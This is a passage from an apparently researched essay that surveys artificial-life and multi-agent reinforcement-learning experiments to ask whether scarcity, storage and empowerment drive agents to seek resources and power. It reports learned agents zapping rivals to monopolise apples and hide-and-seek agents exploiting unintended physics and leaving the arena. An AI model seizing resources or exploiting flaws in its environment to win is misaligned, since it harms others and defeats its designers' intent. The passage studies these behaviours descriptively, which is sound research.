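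Flow-Lenia calculates the same value but treats it as an attraction. Matter moves toward nearby places with a higher value, and also away from crowded places:

flow = (1 − *α*) × (slope of attraction) − *α* × (slope of density)

The weight *α* is the square of the ratio of local density to a critical density, capped at 1. At half the critical density, *α* is 0.25 and attraction has the most influence. At the critical density, *α* is 1 and matter only spreads out. The program then moves each cell's contents along this flow. The shares of a cell's contents that land in different cells always add up to 1, so the total amount of matter stays fixed.

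*Flow-Lenia* compares the two worlds by running 105 random sets of rules in each for 150 steps, starting from a 40-by-40 patch of random matter. In Lenia, most sets led to an empty grid or to a pattern that exploded across it. In Flow-Lenia, the same sets mostly produced compact, separate creatures, although many barely moved.

This single change in physics has a large effect, but much of it follows directly from conserving matter. A fixed, positive amount of matter can't disappear or fill an entire grid at high density. It could still have scattered thinly, but that happened only in rare cases that the researchers set up by hand. The comparison also covers only which shapes can exist and involves no evolution.

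An earlier paper on *Flow-Lenia* includes a comparison that comes closer to showing acquisition as a means to something else. It used an evolutionary search to find patterns that move quickly in one direction, measuring how far a pattern's center of mass traveled in 400 steps. In Flow-Lenia, the search found compact creatures that traveled across the grid. In Lenia, every pattern it found was an exploding one. An explosion that spreads unevenly also shifts the center of mass, so runaway growth may have been a way to score on a task that had nothing to do with growth. This is possible in Lenia because matter isn't conserved there, as it is in Flow-Lenia. But the search in Lenia was also unstable and its patterns scored lower, so it may have ended with explosions simply because they are so common there.

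### Taking as part of the physics

To let creatures evolve, *Flow-Lenia* attaches a list of 45 numbers to the matter in each cell. Like a genome, the list travels with the matter and determines how it responds to its surroundings. Occasionally, the program adds the same random change to every list in a 10-by-10 patch of cells. A change to a single cell would rarely survive, because the neighboring matter would soon overrun it.

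When streams of matter with different genomes reach the same cell, one genome takes over everything there. The program draws the winner at random. If *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on are the arriving amounts, then

probability that genome 1 wins = exp(*m*₁) / [exp(*m*₁) + exp(*m*₂) + …]

Suppose 2 units with genome A meet 1 unit with genome B. A has a 73% chance of winning all 3 units, so it ends up with 2.19 on average, a gain of 0.19 at B's expense. If the amounts are 0.2 and 0.1, A's chance falls to 52% and it ends up with about 0.16 on average, so B gains instead. If each genome's chance of winning were proportional to its amount, neither would gain on average. Which genome gains from contact therefore depends on the formula for these chances and on how dense the matter is.

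The researchers chose this kind of rule for contested cells because it creates competition. It lets a creature convert other creatures' matter, which is the only way to grow in a world with a fixed total of matter. Such growth in Flow-Lenia is therefore not evidence that conservation led creatures to evolve predation, because the rule already included it.

Evolution could still affect how creatures use the rule. *Flow-Lenia* suggests that creatures have reason to protect their matter, but that a lineage which only defends itself stays so small that a single random mutation could wipe it out. In the simulations, some species took over others' territory. Different genomes also formed stable structures together without competing, which the researchers compare to symbiosis.

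### Three worlds with different supplies

*Flow-Lenia* then compares three versions of this world, each run for 500,000 steps with five random seeds.

| World | What happens to matter | How a lineage can grow |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed mass | The total never changes | By converting others' matter |
| Removal and addition | Random patches vanish, and new creatures with random genomes appear in one corner | By converting others' matter, including that of newcomers |
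| Decay and food | Every creature shrinks at a constant rate, and patches of food appear | By eating food or converting others' matter |

On both measures, activity was highest with removal and addition, lower with food and lowest with fixed mass. But both formulas include mass, so a world with twice as much matter gets twice the activity even if the pattern of shares is the same. Total mass was constant only in the fixed-mass world. Dividing activity by total mass reversed the order. The fixed-mass world was then highest on average, although the food world had caught up by the end, and the world with removal and addition was far below both.

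Genetic diversity also grew steadily in the fixed-mass world. It rose faster in the food world but leveled off, and it stayed much lower in the world with removal and addition, even though that was the only world with a supply of new genomes. *Flow-Lenia* explains that the newcomers' genomes all come from the same narrow distribution, while genomes that evolve can drift far outside it.

The corrected result fits the idea that conservation promotes evolution, but the worlds differ in too many ways for a clean test. Removal kills lineages regardless of how well adapted they are, and a lineage that dies out loses all its accumulated activity. The food world adds upkeep and a peaceful way to grow. *Flow-Lenia* concludes instead that the usual predictions about scarce resources and a constant turnover of matter depend heavily on how one models scarcity and turnover.

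The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. *Flow-Lenia* reports p-values below 0.00001 from a Mann–Whitney test, which compares two groups by ranking their values. With five runs in each group, the smallest p-value this test can give is about 0.008. The researchers must have counted more than one value per run, presumably from many time steps, and values from the same run are not independent.

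Activity also depends on the mutation rate and the definition of a species, not just the supply of matter. In the fixed-mass world, activity fell as mutations became more frequent. According to the fitted curves, doubling the mutation rate reduces non-neutral activity by about 30% and count-based activity by about 39%. Two genomes with a tiny difference count as separate species even if they produce identical creatures, which also affects measured activity.

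### One conservation law, six ways to settle a contest

*Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, a newer study, comes closer to separating conservation from the rule for taking. It keeps the total mass fixed in every run and changes only what happens when different genomes reach the same cell. The runs used the same starting conditions on a 512-by-512 grid and lasted 500,000 steps, with five seeds for each rule.

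| Rule for a contested cell | Non-neutral activity |
|---|---|
| Average the arriving genomes, weighted by mass | Almost none |
| Draw one genome in proportion to mass | Fairly low |
| Draw one genome with the exponential formula | High, but varies widely between runs |
| Choose one by its similarity to the others, without chance | High, but varies widely between runs |
| Draw each of the 45 numbers separately | Second highest |
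| Draw one by mass and fit with the surroundings ("negotiation") | Highest |

Conserving matter is therefore not enough to produce high activity. With the same fixed total, activity can be almost zero or high, depending on the rule for contested cells. The near-zero result is partly an artifact of how variants are counted. Averaging gives nearly every cell a slightly different genome, and only identical genomes count as the same variant, so no variant can spread. The proportional, exponential and negotiation rules are easier to compare fairly because they all pass on one complete genome, and activity differed among them too.

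Before applying the exponential formula, the negotiation rule multiplies each stream's mass by 100 and by a number for how well its matter fits the surroundings. Suppose a stream of 0.02 units has a fit of 2 and a stream of 0.03 units has a fit of 1. The exponents are 4 and 3, so the smaller stream wins 73% of the time. A lineage can keep territory where it fits well even when more matter of another kind flows in. Under this rule, having more matter doesn't automatically lead to gaining more, and evolution is more active.

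The study also reran 40 of its simulated universes on grids of six sizes. After 320,000 steps, the smallest grids contained 46.5 different genomes on average, and a few genomes held most of the mass. Grids with 36 times the area contained 181.5 on average, and the mass was spread much more evenly. Dominance by a few lineages may be partly due to small grids. The difference between sizes could also be a matter of time, since the largest grids had perhaps not settled by the end.

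### Separating conservation from taking

None of these experiments independently varies whether matter is conserved and whether creatures can take it from each other. An experiment could do this with four versions of the same world, one for each combination.

Flow-Lenia's fixed-mass world would need a peaceful source of growth. Lineages there can grow only by taking matter from others, so if streams kept their own genomes when they met, no lineage could ever grow. Upkeep could, for example, slowly turn every creature's body into loose material on the ground, which any creature could absorb. In the conserved versions, this would be the only source of loose material. In the other versions, matter lost to upkeep would disappear and new material would appear at the same average rate, so creatures would face similar scarcity whether or not the total was fixed.

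Taking should also be a heritable ability that starts at zero and uses energy, so that evolution can increase it or drop it. The researchers would record how much of each lineage's growth came from other living creatures and how much energy the lineage kept spending on the ability to take. They would also need control runs in which chance alone decided every contest, to measure how much apparent taking arises from random drift.

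Conserving matter gives creatures another reason to take it from each other. If the total is fixed at 1,000 units and living bodies contain 900, only 100 are left on the ground, so a lineage that hoards matter leaves less for the others. With a steady inflow, a rival's hoard doesn't reduce the supply of new matter. If this difference is important, taking should evolve further in the conserved version, especially where bodies contain most of the matter. If taking evolves equally far in both versions, scarcity and an opportunity to seize things are enough to explain it, and conserving matter adds little. The second result is quite plausible, because Tierra's hyper-parasites evolved to capture processor time in a world where no creature had to collect matter.

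## Does scarcity make learning agents fight, share or overharvest?

Tierra's programs came to capture each other's processor time because it was scarce, although nothing in Tierra conserved matter. If scarcity and an opportunity to take things are enough to produce conflict, agents that share a food supply should fight more when an experimenter reduces it. Experiments with reinforcement learners partly confirm this, but the result also depends on how the food grows back, whether agents can keep each other away from it, and how well they learn.

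In most of these experiments, the designer rewards agents for collecting food, so collecting it is their goal, not a means to something else. What agents do to each other, or to the food stock, to collect more later is better evidence about power-seeking.

### The Gathering game

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a game called Gathering. Two agents move around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. A collected apple returns after a fixed number of steps, regardless of how many others are left, so the agents can't overharvest. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and an agent hit twice leaves the game for a set time. Hits bring no reward or penalty, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself while the other is gone.

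The researchers varied how long apples took to return and how long an agent stayed out of play after being hit. Each agent learned independently with DQN for 40 million steps. The researchers measured aggression by how often agents fired, relative to the time both were in play. Agents fired more when apples returned slowly or hits removed a rival for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When the firing rate changed with further training, it almost always rose.

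A rough calculation helps explain the pattern. Suppose an agent can collect at most one apple every two steps, two agents split the supply evenly, and uncollected apples don't pile up.

| Apples supplied per step | Agent's intake with a rival | Agent's intake alone | Gain per step from the rival's absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
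| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

When there are enough apples, an agent gains nothing by removing its rival, because it is already collecting as fast as it can. Leibo and colleagues also observed that even far-sighted agents did not learn to attack when apples were very abundant.

The gain from removing the rival is largest at a supply of 0.5. Below that, the gain shrinks because there are fewer apples to take, but an agent that stops to aim also misses fewer apples. At any supply of 0.5 or less, 25 steps without the rival make up for as many as 25 steps spent aiming. So moderate scarcity creates the largest absolute incentive to attack, and deeper scarcity does not increase the gain relative to the loss.

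Leibo and colleagues also measured the incentive to attack separately from what the agents had learned. They took peaceful policies from worlds with plenty of apples and short removals, and aggressive policies from worlds with few apples and long removals. They then played these policies against each other under each combination of apple supply and removal length. Most of the social dilemmas they found were prisoner's dilemmas, in which each agent does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither attacked. Against an aggressive opponent, a peaceful agent never has the apples to itself, but an agent that attacks back sometimes does, because the two take turns removing each other.

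### Planning horizon, network size and experience

Attacking takes time and pays off only later, so it should appeal more to far-sighted agents. Agents with a larger discount factor did learn to attack more readily.

Larger neural networks also made agents more aggressive in Gathering. Leibo and colleagues think this is because aiming at a moving rival takes more network capacity than walking to an apple. In Wolfpack, two wolves earn more if both are near the prey when one catches it. Cooperating was the harder skill in that game, and larger networks led to more cooperation. More capacity therefore seems to help agents learn whichever behavior is harder, rather than making them more aggressive in general.

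Agents that trained on a larger store of past experience attacked less. The proposed explanation is that practice improves dodging more than aiming. Network size and the store of experience, unlike the planning horizon, don't change what the agent is trying to maximize, so both results support the view that behavior depends on the learner.

### A food supply that agents can exhaust

In Gathering, taking an apple never reduces later growth. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, changed that rule. In their game, often called Harvest, the chance that an apple regrows in an empty spot depends on how many apples remain within a distance of 2:

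| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Forever |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

Thinning out a patch therefore slows its regrowth up to tenfold, and stripping it bare stops regrowth until the game restarts after 1,000 steps. Agents can fire a beam that takes any agent it hits out of the game for 25 steps.

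One agent's reward reveals little about the state of the group, so Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures:

- Efficiency is the number of apples the whole group collects per step.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.
- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play, as opposed to removed by the beam.

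If *N* agents collect *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on, then

equality = 1 − (sum of |*Rᵢ* − *Rⱼ*| over all ordered pairs) / (2*N* × total collected)

Two agents that collect 30 and 10 apples have an equality of 1 − 40/160, or 0.75. If one of twelve agents collects all the apples, equality is about 0.08. Sustainability is about 500 when agents collect apples steadily through a 1,000-step game, and about 250 when they collect steadily but the apples run out halfway.

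Learning went through three phases. For roughly the first 900 games, agents wandered, collected apples as they found them and learned not to use the beam, which brought them nothing. Apples stayed plentiful during this phase. Then the agents became too good at harvesting. At the low point, they stripped the map about halfway through each game and collected less than half as many apples per game as when they had moved at random.

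From about game 1,500, agents learned that removing a rival left more apples for themselves when apples were very scarce. Over time, they began firing even when apples were more plentiful. Peace fell, but efficiency and sustainability recovered and slightly passed their original levels because fewer agents were harvesting at any one time. For example, if each of twelve agents spends a third of its time out of play, only eight are harvesting on average.

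When the researchers disabled the beam, agents often exhausted the apples before the end, and sustainability stayed much lower. *Gossip Agents* (2026) concludes that sustainability in Harvest comes from excluding competitors rather than from voluntary restraint. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) describes the same collapse among selfish agents, whose collective return fell as they learned to collect more efficiently.

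The agents' own harvesting caused this shortage, not a cut in supply. Conflict began during the shortage and continued when apples were plentiful. Agents may have kept attacking because it protected future apples, or because a habit learned in scarcity carried over to similar situations. The phases alone don't show which explanation is right.

A lone agent on a small map learned to harvest almost optimally without exhausting the apples. The apples regrew by the same rule and the agent used a similar learning algorithm, but no other agent could take what it left. This suggests that sharing the apples was the problem, though the map also differed.

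### What happens when agents can exclude others

Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents to see whether private control would lead to restraint. That agent learned to stay in a smaller area, drive the others out and keep a healthy stock of apples there. It collected more apples than the others, which used up most of the apples on the rest of the map.

In the next experiment, all twelve agents had the beam, but walls divided the map into regions. Outcomes were more unequal when each region had a single entrance than when it had several or there were no walls. As in the maze with blocking, the layout made some positions valuable because an agent there could keep others out. On the basic map with single entrances, the first agent to learn to do this lost its advantage over time, but it kept the advantage when one region was more productive than the others.

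The researchers also measured the incentive to use the beam with a Schelling diagram, which plots the average return from each of two choices against the number of agents making one of them. After 3,000 games, agents whose policy was to use the beam got higher average returns than those whose policy was not to, however many others used it. The stable outcome was therefore for everyone to use it, although the group did best when seven agents did not. Attacking still raised an agent's own return, which supports the idea that attacks late in training were more than a leftover habit.

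Later versions of the game keep the same basic structure. In HarvestPatch, apples grow in separate patches that never recover once empty, and a hit from the beam removes an agent for 50 steps. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) notes that agents can use the beam to reduce the effective group size, as in the original.

### Scarcity can also lead to cooperation or avoidance

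*Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) describes a world of 16,384 small machine-code programs that start as random bytes and evolve. In each round, every program receives 24 units of energy and meets a partner. Each instruction uses 1 unit, and a compact program can copy itself over its partner in 11 instructions. An instruction called STEAL takes energy from the partner, but the thief receives only 80% of it and the rest disappears.

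A program that steals 16 units from a peaceful partner ends the round with a gain of 25.8, and the partner ends with a loss of 3. If both steal 16 units, each gains 9.8, and if neither steals, each gains 13. A program therefore does better by stealing whatever its partner does, yet stealing remained rare in the evolved populations, even when partners met at random and could not remember each other.

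The reason is that energy also determines how fast a program runs. Thieves drain the energy that both partners need to copy themselves. Peaceful programs build up reserves over many rounds, so they run faster and can overwrite a thief before it finishes. In further tests, the average share of thieves stayed between 17% and 21% as the proportion of stolen energy they received varied from 25% to 95%.

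Jha and colleagues studied scarcity using programs that earned energy by solving sums alone or jointly. A program received free energy only when its reserves fell below a threshold. Programs solved fewer sums of both kinds as free energy became more plentiful. Under severe scarcity, they came to favor the joint task over the safer solo one, and stealing rose, then declined.

Scarcity did encourage joint work in this case, but it also encouraged solo work. The main experiments on stealing kept the supply at 24 units, so they don't show that scarcity reduces theft. Peaceful programs still reproduce by overwriting their neighbors, so "cooperation" here means only that they don't steal energy.

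Scarcity can also make it more useful to learn from others. In a foraging model with 50 agents, *Social learning moderates the tradeoffs between efficiency, stability, and equity* (2025) compared worlds with 15, 10 and 5 patches of 500 food items each. The most efficient level of social learning rose as the number of patches fell, presumably because a lone searcher was less likely to find food. This gives agents an incentive to cooperate but doesn't show that they would learn to.

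Similarly, *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compared groups of agents with fixed harvesting rules. Altruistic groups, which preserved more of the resource, did better when its growth rate was 0.2. Selfish groups did better at 0.6, because some altruists harvested too little to survive.

Theorists sometimes build this pattern into their models. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (2026) assumes that heavy consumption becomes more attractive relative to restraint as the resource recovers. That assumption may fit a community with sensible rules for periods of scarcity, but not the learners in Harvest, which kept collecting until nothing was left.

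Scarcity may also make agents avoid each other. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) simulated prey that eat food items and predators that eat prey. Each newborn learns how to move from scratch but inherits its rewards, including one for being near other prey. When food returned at 0.4 items per step instead of 0.5 or 0.6, more prey inherited a negative reward for being near other prey. The researchers suggest that foraging alone mattered more than grouping together against predators.

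However, the food supply also changed the average number of predators, from 18.5 at the lowest rate to 25.4 at the highest, so prey in the poorest world needed less protection. Extinctions also distort the comparison, because the results cover five of six runs at a rate of 0.4 but only five of thirteen at 0.6. Prey couldn't attack each other, so the experiment couldn't test whether scarcity makes them fight.

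Cooperation does not necessarily rise or fall steadily as scarcity increases. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) reports that language-model agents traded most under medium survival pressure, since agents under high pressure died quickly.

### Supply and crowding in large evolving populations

In an evolving population, cutting the food supply also reduces the number of agents, so each survivor may not have much less to eat. Bejjani and colleagues started populations of 128 to 8,192 agents on identical 256-by-256 maps, and all of them reached a similar size within 50,000 steps. On average, the smallest starting group peaked at 3,178 agents and the largest at 4,026. The starting number had no significant effect on whether agents evolved their long inland trips for food.

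The amount of food did. When Bejjani and colleagues varied the fraction of cells that began with biomass, the populations that survived had these average peaks:

| Cells that start with biomass | Peak population |
|---|---|
| 1/16 | 1,608 |
| 1/8 | 2,466 |
| 1/4 | 3,786 |
| 1/2 | 5,353 |

Populations in richer worlds evolved inland foraging more consistently and went extinct less often. A poorer world supports fewer agents, so fewer mutations occur that could lead to the skill. Agents coped better with slow energy growth, and still evolved inland foraging consistently when energy grew at 3% of the usual rate.

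These agents could not attack. In a different map where agents could, the researchers halved the damage per attack. Attacks became rarer because they were less useful, even though the population grew and more agents lived on the same fixed stock of biomass.

Crowding can increase competition in simpler models, as expected. In *Involution game with migration and spatial heterogeneity of social resources* (2026), agents choose how hard to compete for local resources. Agents in denser populations chose high effort more often, even when resources were evenly spread. When one region had twice the resources of the other, every agent chose high effort regardless of density. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, likewise finds with language-model agents that the ratio of capacity to population determines whether sophistication helps or harms the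 group.

### Incentive or learning signal?

Cutting supply changes the incentive to compete, but it also gives agents fewer rewards to learn from. In the rough calculation for Gathering, an agent that shares a supply of 1 apple per step collects 500 apples in a 1,000-step game, but only 25 when the supply is 0.05 per step. Where agents can starve, scarcity also shortens their lives and shrinks the population. It changes where they go and whom they meet, which affects the behaviors they try.

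Leibo and colleagues counted how often agents fired, not how often they hit, which could make the agents look more aggressive than they are. An agent with no apple to collect loses nothing by firing and may not have learned to prefer any other action, so some of the extra firing in scarce worlds could come from idle agents.

Food supply can affect whether agents learn to forage well, even when they cannot fight. In *Environmental requirements for the use of social information by artificial life agents*, Charterton, Borg and Ekárt (2026) evolved small neural networks to find food and avoid poison. They ran 20,000 simulations with 30 to 70 agents, 40 to 60 items and between one and two food items per poison item. Agents ignored each other when they met. Populations reached the target for competent foraging more often when food made up a larger share of the items, and less often when there were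 more agents. The total number of items made little difference.

Population size also affects exploration. In *Neural MMO* (2019), a large multi-agent game, agents explored more of the map when there were more of them, because competition gave them a reason to spread out. If a cut in the food supply shrinks the population, the remaining agents could therefore explore less just when food is harder to find.

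Giving agents the same number of rewards is not enough to remove the problem. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) describes a maze-like task with 101 moves, three of which lead to a reward. Removing four unrewarded moves raised the proportion of rewarded ones, yet agents exploring at random reached the exit less often. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) uses a mathematical model of learning to pursue a moving target, and finds that learning slows mainly when few actions earn a high reward, not when the reward comes late. Removing apples probably slows learning in this way, by leaving fewer actions that earn a high reward.

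No study described here varies scarcity while keeping the learning signal fixed, but several have partial controls. The payoff tables for Gathering and the Schelling diagrams for Harvest use policies that have stopped learning, so they measure incentives directly but don't explain why each policy developed. Jha and colleagues switched off mutation to check that random damage to the STEAL instruction was not the only reason thieves were rare.

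Bejjani and colleagues compared sets of 4 large worlds, 16 medium ones and 64 small ones, with the same total area, starting resources and starting agents in each set. Inland foraging evolved in all the large worlds and 15 of the medium ones, but unreliably in the small ones. So the number of agents evolving together matters, not just the total number of attempts.

Hamon and colleagues came closest to a control when they transplanted foragers into sparse and rich worlds. The foragers' networks no longer changed, so new training could not explain why some of them ate more greedily in the sparse worlds. The difference may still reflect what they had learned about scarcity before the test.

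### How the three views fare

If acquiring resources is useful in almost any world, agents should keep gathering when resources are plentiful, even as open conflict declines. Gathering fits this prediction only weakly, because the designer rewarded every apple. Removing rivals, by contrast, was only a means to get more apples, and it stopped being useful once an agent could collect no faster alone. Abundance removed the motive, much as free flipping did in the Bit Universe.

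The structural view, which predicts that the effect of scarcity depends on what agents can do about it, fits the widest range of results. Harvesters with a beam fought and kept their apples, harvesters without one ran out of apples, and an agent that could defend a territory looked after it. Weaker attacks led to less fighting in a more crowded world. In *Tapes Together Strong*, stealing failed because energy also controlled speed and reproduction.

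If the response to scarcity depends on the learner and its training, different agents should respond differently to the same shortage. The effects of network size and stored experience in Gathering fit this prediction. So does *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026), in which cooperators learned to move toward richer patches. Their clusters were much weaker if defectors had learned alongside them (a clustering score of 7.9 instead of 24.7). But training partners are also part of the world an agent adapts to, so this result doesn't count against the structural view.

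### A matched comparison

One could separate the incentive from the learning signal by adding private apples to Gathering. In the shared worlds, either agent could collect any apple. In the private worlds, each apple would belong to one agent, and the other could not collect it. The beam would work in the same way everywhere. With the limits assumed earlier, the four worlds would be:

| World | Each agent's intake per step | Gain per step from the rival's absence |
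|---|---|---|
| Scarce, shared | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Scarce, private | 0.1 | 0 |
| Plentiful, shared | 0.5 | 0 |
| Plentiful, private | 0.5 | 0 |

Until someone learned to attack, agents in the two scarce worlds would earn rewards equally often, but only those in the world with shared apples would gain by removing a rival. Suppose agents in the scarce worlds ended up firing on 12% of steps with shared apples and 5% with private ones, and agents in both plentiful worlds fired on 3%. Scarcity would have raised firing by 9 percentage points with shared apples and by 2 with private ones, where attacking gained nothing. The incentive to remove rivals would therefore account for 7 of the 9 points.

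All agents should start as copies of a policy that can already collect apples and hit a moving rival, so that no agent fails to attack only because it never learned to aim. Games should have a fixed length and no starvation, and the researchers should count hits as well as shots. They should also stop the policies from learning and then measure the payoff from attacking, using Schelling diagrams like those in *SocialJax* (2025), a set of test environments for social dilemmas.

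If the structural view is right, attacks should rise mainly in the scarce, shared world. If they rose similarly in the scarce, private world, that would mean the learning signal had produced much of the apparent conflict. Repeating the experiment with networks of several sizes would also test the third view, because the gain from attacking would stay the same while the agents' ability to learn to attack changed.

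## Do storage, tools and seizure matter more than scarcity?

Agents in Gathering and Harvest received the reward for an apple as soon as they collected it, so they could not save apples for later. If food can be stored, even an agent with enough to eat today may have a reason to collect more.

### Ten seasons and a spare unit of food

Suppose an agent needs one unit of food in each of ten seasons. A harvest yields exactly one unit with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, and the agent dies in the first season it can't eat. With no reserve, it survives only if all ten harvests succeed, which happens 10.7% of the time. One spare unit that keeps indefinitely lets it survive one failure, whenever that comes:

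0.8¹⁰ + 10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2 = 0.376, or 37.6%

A second spare raises the chance of survival to 67.8%, so the second adds slightly more than the first. After that the gains shrink. Four spares give 96.7%, and ten make survival certain.

If the one spare spoils after the first season, survival drops to 13.4%, because the spare can only make up for a failure in that season. Even a hundred such spares would not raise survival above 13.4%.

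Changing the reliability of the harvest has a less obvious effect:

| Chance that a harvest succeeds | Survival with no reserve | Survival with one lasting spare |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 34.9% | 73.6% |
| 80% | 10.7% | 37.6% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.1% |

A food reserve is useless if harvests never fail. If an agent faces ten harvests and each has a 50% chance of failing, a single spare is nearly useless too, because the agent should expect five failures. Five spares would give it a 62% chance of covering every failure. The motive to stockpile therefore comes from uncertain harvests and food that keeps, while scarcity affects how large a reserve is worth having.

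So far the agent has been alone. With two agents and plenty of spare units, each can stockpile without harming the other. If there is only one spare unit, the agent that holds it survives 37.6% of the time and the other 10.7%, so the fixed supply turns a harmless motive to stockpile into a conflict of interest. Sharing doesn't remove the problem. If they save the unit for whoever fails first, each survives 21.5% of the time, less than the 24.2% they would each get by tossing a coin for it. This is because the first failure tends to come sooner with two agents, which leaves more seasons for a second one. Whether the agents then fight also depends on whether one can take the unit from the other.

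### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI gave agents objects that they could move, hold and put out of a rival's reach. One to three hiders and one to three seekers played in an arena with walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. For the first 96 of 240 steps, the seekers couldn't move and nobody received a reward. At each later step, hiders received 1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and seekers received the opposite. Any agent could grab a nearby object or lock it in place, but only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

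At first hiders ran and seekers chased. After about 25 million games, hiders learned to push boxes together or against walls and lock them to make a shelter. After another 75 million, seekers learned to drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in. Ten million games later, hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building. The researchers expected the contest to end there, but after 380 million games in total, seekers learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto an unlocked box and ride it to the shelter. Hiders then learned to lock all the boxes as well as the ramps before building.

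Agents could ride boxes because the physics let them push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent that held the box it stood on moved the box too. The last round of locking was therefore a defense against a move the designers had allowed by accident. Hiders also found exploits, such as leaving the arena behind a screen of boxes.

Abundance doesn't remove the motive to control a good when rivals can use it against you. With enough apples in Gathering, an agent gained nothing by removing its rival. In hide-and-seek, however, seekers could ride each additional box, so hiders had more boxes to lock, and teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time.

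In one variant of the game, set in a simpler arena with one room in a corner, agents could lock boxes but not ramps. Hiders could no longer disable the ramp, so they pulled it into the room and blocked the doors with boxes.

When the researchers removed the walls from the main arena, the contest stopped after four stages, or after two if each team had only one agent. A wall can serve as one side of a shelter, so removing it changes how much agents gain from building one. But the researchers emphasize that varied arenas make tool use easier to discover. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

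In another variant, seekers earned reward by eating food pellets, and hiders lost the same amount. Hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes, rather than building a fort around the food as the researchers had expected. Like the agent at the mouth of the dead-end corridor, they benefited from controlling where a rival could go.

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) cites this experiment, and there are good reasons to read it as a case of resource control. The reward did not depend directly on boxes or ramps, so agents controlled them purely as means. They also did so under different objectives, since hiders that earned extra reward for eating while hidden built their forts around the food.

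But the game was zero-sum, so conflict was part of the goal, as it was for Sims's fighting creatures. Each game ended after 240 steps, and a locked box had no value after that, so no agent could accumulate anything. Hiders locked ramps to stop one particular threat, not to prepare for whatever they might later want to do. The experiment shows that agents can learn to take objects that matter to their task and keep them from opponents, but it can't show that they would gather things useful for many different goals, or that they would compete for boxes if their goals didn't already clash.

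### Rewarding control itself

One way to study all-purpose means is to give the agent no task and reward it for being able to affect what happens next. Empowerment measures this ability. In its simplest form, which Belikov (2026) explains in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, the empowerment of a state *s* is

*E*(*s*) = max *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*)

Here *A* is the agent's action and *S*′ is the next state. *I* is their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the next state. The maximum is over all ways of choosing among the actions.

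In Belikov's example, an agent stands in a cell with four open neighbors. Each of its four moves leads to a different cell, so its empowerment is 2 bits. In a corridor, where walking into a wall leaves the agent where it is, its moves have only three possible results, so its empowerment is 1.58 bits. If the agent moved to a random neighbor whatever it chose, its empowerment would be zero, even though it could end up in four places.

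Unlike POWER, empowerment doesn't involve reward functions. An agent that has shut down has zero empowerment, although its POWER in the two-room world was 1/2.

In a large world, nobody can calculate empowerment exactly. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates it using skills, which are policies that each run for many steps. While the agent learns a range of skills, a classifier learns to guess which skill the agent is using from where the skill started and where it led. If the guesses are good, the skills have distinct effects, and the classifier's success gives a lower bound on the empowerment of the starting state. A separate policy learns to go to states where this estimate is high.

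The researchers tried the method in a fast version of Crafter, a survival game much like a two-dimensional Minecraft. In each episode, the agent spent 100 steps looking for an empowered state and up to 900 carrying out a randomly chosen skill from there. It received no reward for any task. After a billion steps of training, it reached in each episode 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie. The best earlier result for agents that explore without a task reward was about 5.5.

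In one episode, the agent collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword in the first 100 steps. From there, different skills led it to make a pickaxe, collect stone, build a furnace or plant a sapling. Early in training, agents built shelters from plants and crafting tables at night, when enemies appear. Agents rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but crafted little, so toolmaking was probably more than a by-product of avoiding death.

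The achievement count partly reflects how the agents explored. The full reward for skills includes a term that discourages exploration, and Ji and colleagues phased that term in during training. Agents reached far fewer achievements when it was applied from the start. They reached more than nine when it was left out, but their value estimates then no longer gave a lower bound on empowerment. The shelters and the fighting come from single training runs chosen as examples.

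A bigger qualification is that the researchers chose what the agent would be rewarded for controlling. They measured empowerment over only the 12 numbers that describe its inventory, out of 1,345 in its observation. They left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent empowered over its health would value being able to lower it. But an agent rewarded for control over its inventory has an obvious reason to be interested in materials.

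In another of their experiments, this choice changed where a simulated four-legged robot went in an arena with a ball, though the physics stayed the same. When empowerment covered all 42 features of the scene, the robot walked to the middle of the arena, where it had the most room to move. When empowerment covered only the ball's position, the robot walked to the ball.

### Would agents gather useless materials?

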